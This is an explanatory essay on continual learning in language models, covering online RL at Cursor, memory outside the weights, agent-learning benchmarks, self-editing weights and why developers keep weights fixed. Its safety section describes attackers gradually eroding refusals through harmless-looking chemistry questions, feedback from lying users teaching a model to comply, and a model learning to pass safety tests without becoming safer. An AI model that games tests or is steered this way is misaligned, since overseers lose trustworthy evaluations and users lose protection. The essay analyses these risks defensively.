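The coding assistant Cursor applied a similar approach to a language model. In September 2025, its developer reported that it was training the model that suggests code by reinforcement learning on users' responses, and releasing new versions throughout the day. In the company's example, the model gets a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if it suggests nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

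0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to suggest something only if p is above 25%. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

These figures show that the model became more useful to current users, but they don't measure forgetting. If the model got worse at a rarely used programming language, the overall acceptance rate would hardly change. Training on the model's own suggestions may limit forgetting, as it did in the comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Each round produces a separate version, so the company can go back to an earlier one if an update goes badly.

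### Memory outside the weights

Most language models keep the same weights from one release to the next. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the developer collects feedback, trains a new version and evaluates it before releasing it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) still describes language models in general as trained once and then frozen.

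A system with fixed weights can still adapt. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three places where the adaptation can happen, and these differ in how easily a developer can undo a mistake.

| What changes | Example | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context | Earlier turns of a conversation | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
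| An external store | Notes, documents, user profiles | Until someone deletes it | Delete or correct the entry |
| The weights | Training on users' corrections | Through all later sessions | Restore an earlier version, which also loses everything learned since |

The external store takes several forms. In retrieval, the system searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. Chatbots summarize past conversations in a profile and load it when a new conversation starts. Coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. When a long task fills the context, the system replaces the history with a summary. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, compares a system that uses these stores to a person with anterograde amnesia who relies on diaries and whiteboards.

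Notes can record lessons as well as facts. An early example is *CLIN* (2023), an agent that kept a written memory of what it learned from tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world, without changing its weights. On repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points higher than Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from written reflections. Its memory raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points, and further updates to the memory added 7 more.

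More recent systems get larger gains, but they need more computation. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) introduces KEEL, which builds, checks and applies a store of knowledge for an agent. KEEL raised the share of tasks solved by 4.2 to 21.7 percentage points across three models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, solving about 50% more tasks than before, but its cost per attempt rose from $0.19 to $0.80, so each solved task cost about 2.8 times as much. Training the weights instead would cost more at the start but would not raise the cost of each later answer.

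### How much agents gain from experience

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that in many benchmarks, a system receives a finished history and then answers questions about it. This shows whether the system can find old information, but not whether it acquired a new ability during the test.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of tasks with a hidden structure that an agent can discover only through experience. In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, using up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Prices are in cents for one group of products and in dollars for others, and an agent that remembers this needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong.

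To separate learning from general ability, they run each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh each time. The normalized gain is

Gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Suppose an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it. It has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. A stronger agent that goes from 70 to 73 scores higher overall but gains only 3 of a possible 30 points, or 10%.

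Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the full history in its context had the highest gain of any system, 25.4%. When the same model kept its own notes instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. The agents often relied too much on their latest observations, or held on to mistaken early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them. Fixed weights therefore don't remove the conflict between stability and plasticity, because an agent can keep all its notes and still fail to notice that some are out of date.

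All the models in this test predate the summer of 2026, so the scores may understate what current agents can do. The ranking of the memory systems may also change with task length, because a full history works best while it fits into the context, and a system that selects and compresses its memories becomes more useful once the history no longer fits.

Other benchmarks measure what an agent carries from one task to another. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL (Shu and colleagues, 2026), which uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning. It tests both an agent's memory and its ability to combine what it learned on different tasks. *AhaBench* (2026) varies the experience a model gets before a fixed test. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, whose score rose by 12.57 points. But every model lost much of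 the gain it had made with hints once the hints were removed, mainly because it could no longer explain the hidden story in full.

### Why developers keep the weights fixed

Forgetting is one reason, and it can affect a model's safety training as well as its knowledge and skills. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. In Abro and Tahir's fine-tuning experiments, training a model on harmless questions about pronouns made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

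User feedback is also unreliable. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a coding assistant that refuses a request from a user, who then says they are a security professional. Suppose 95 out of 100 people who say this are telling the truth. A model that learns from user satisfaction gets a good rating each time it complies, including from the five who are lying, so it learns to comply with everyone.

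Some users may also manipulate the training on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions, each making the model slightly less likely to refuse dangerous ones. Such an attack affects all users if they share one updating model, but only the attacker's own session or store if the weights are fixed.

Giving each user a separate copy of the model would confine the damage to that copy but cost more. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which costs only about a dollar a month to store at the price Prabhu and colleagues used. Running the copies is the larger problem. A server normally processes many users' requests together with one set of weights, but with personal weights it would have to load a different set for each user, unless the copies differed only in small modules.

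In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a model worked through a long series of tasks for one user, and the DAgger method trained its weights on a teacher's labels after each round from the 23rd onwards. The 177 rounds of training took 263 hours of processor time and cost $1,182, plus $71 for the labels. The trained model solved 47 to 52 of 100 new tasks, compared with 13 to 26 for the untrained one. A company might pay that much for an assistant that knows its business, but the price is far too high for an ordinary chatbot user.

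The last reason concerns safety testing, which relies on users getting the same model that the testers examined. Once the weights change in use, the test results describe an earlier model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi raised this problem at Davos in early 2026, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Testing after every update would be very expensive, and a model that learns from the tests might learn to pass them without becoming safer.

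The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limits on how far a model may drift before it needs retesting, logs of what it has learned, and separate weights for safety behaviour and for new learning. A limit on average drift could miss the most important changes, because a model that answers differently on only one request in 10,000 has hardly drifted on average, even if that request is for help with a weapon. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting a system through many possible histories before its release to see how they affect its behaviour. They would also do this for systems with fixed weights, since memory and long conversations already change how those behave.

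### What survives when a model edits its own weights

In two papers from November 2026, language models changed their own weights by writing code, without gradient descent. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models of four sizes access to their own weights and to their graded answers on mathematics problems. In its best session, the model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points. The model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

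Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, after which the largest model could solve almost nothing. The undamaged model then found and repaired the fault in this copy using only text problems in mathematics. The repaired copy also regained 83% of the original accuracy on six image tests, so its image abilities must have survived in the other weights even though it could no longer use them. However, noise in a few rows is a much simpler fault than the many small changes that training on a new task makes, so the result does not show that a model can undo ordinary forgetting.

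In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), the system adopts an edit only if it improves the model's performance on problems hidden from the model during editing. Fan and colleagues used a similar check in their best sessions. Such a check would catch a collapse like that of the 9-billion-weight model, but it protects old abilities only if the hidden problems test them.

### Must the weights change?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think a learner must never stop updating. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast about their new company, Oak Lab, they base this view on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. They conclude that whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation and needs constant correction. Sutton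 calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

The evidence for continual backpropagation, however, concerns loss of plasticity, and the method does not protect old knowledge. The big world hypothesis is a good argument for continued learning of some kind, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen in the weights, since an external store can also grow and change.

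Other researchers expect today's language models to start updating their weights during use soon. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, mentioning "some evidence" that he did not specify. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, while Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five major papers away. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* cites two designs from Google, Hope and the earlier Titans. Titans has a memory module that changes its own weights during use whenever the input is surprising, and it kept its accuracy above 90% on a test with texts of a million tokens.

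These designs show that weights can store recent text, but the experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just forgets a little less. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would have to find its own training data and work out for itself what problem it was solving. According to the essay, the first uses are likely to be modest. A developer would compute the updates offline and share them among many users, or a company would pay for a model trained on its own code and documents. Both approaches would still allow testing of each version before release.

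A third group thinks that larger models, external memory and regular retraining will be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that language models would transform society even if they never learned continually. Both can point to what models with fixed weights already do, including much of the work of software engineers. The experiments on yearly and monthly web data also support regular updates with replay, which produced models nearly as good as retrained ones with a fraction of the computation.

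There is good evidence for this third position when the model is learning facts. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about recent disasters, putting the right article in the prompt worked slightly better than training the weights by self-distillation. The case for changing the weights is stronger for skills that are hard to write down. In *Continual-ARC*, training at least doubled the typical number of new tasks the model solved. In *Continual Learning Bench*, even the best system, which kept its full history in its context, captured only a quarter of the possible gain. But the two tests use different tasks and models. A fair comparison would give the same model the same experience, either as notes or as training data, with the same budget in each case, and then test it on both new and old tasks.
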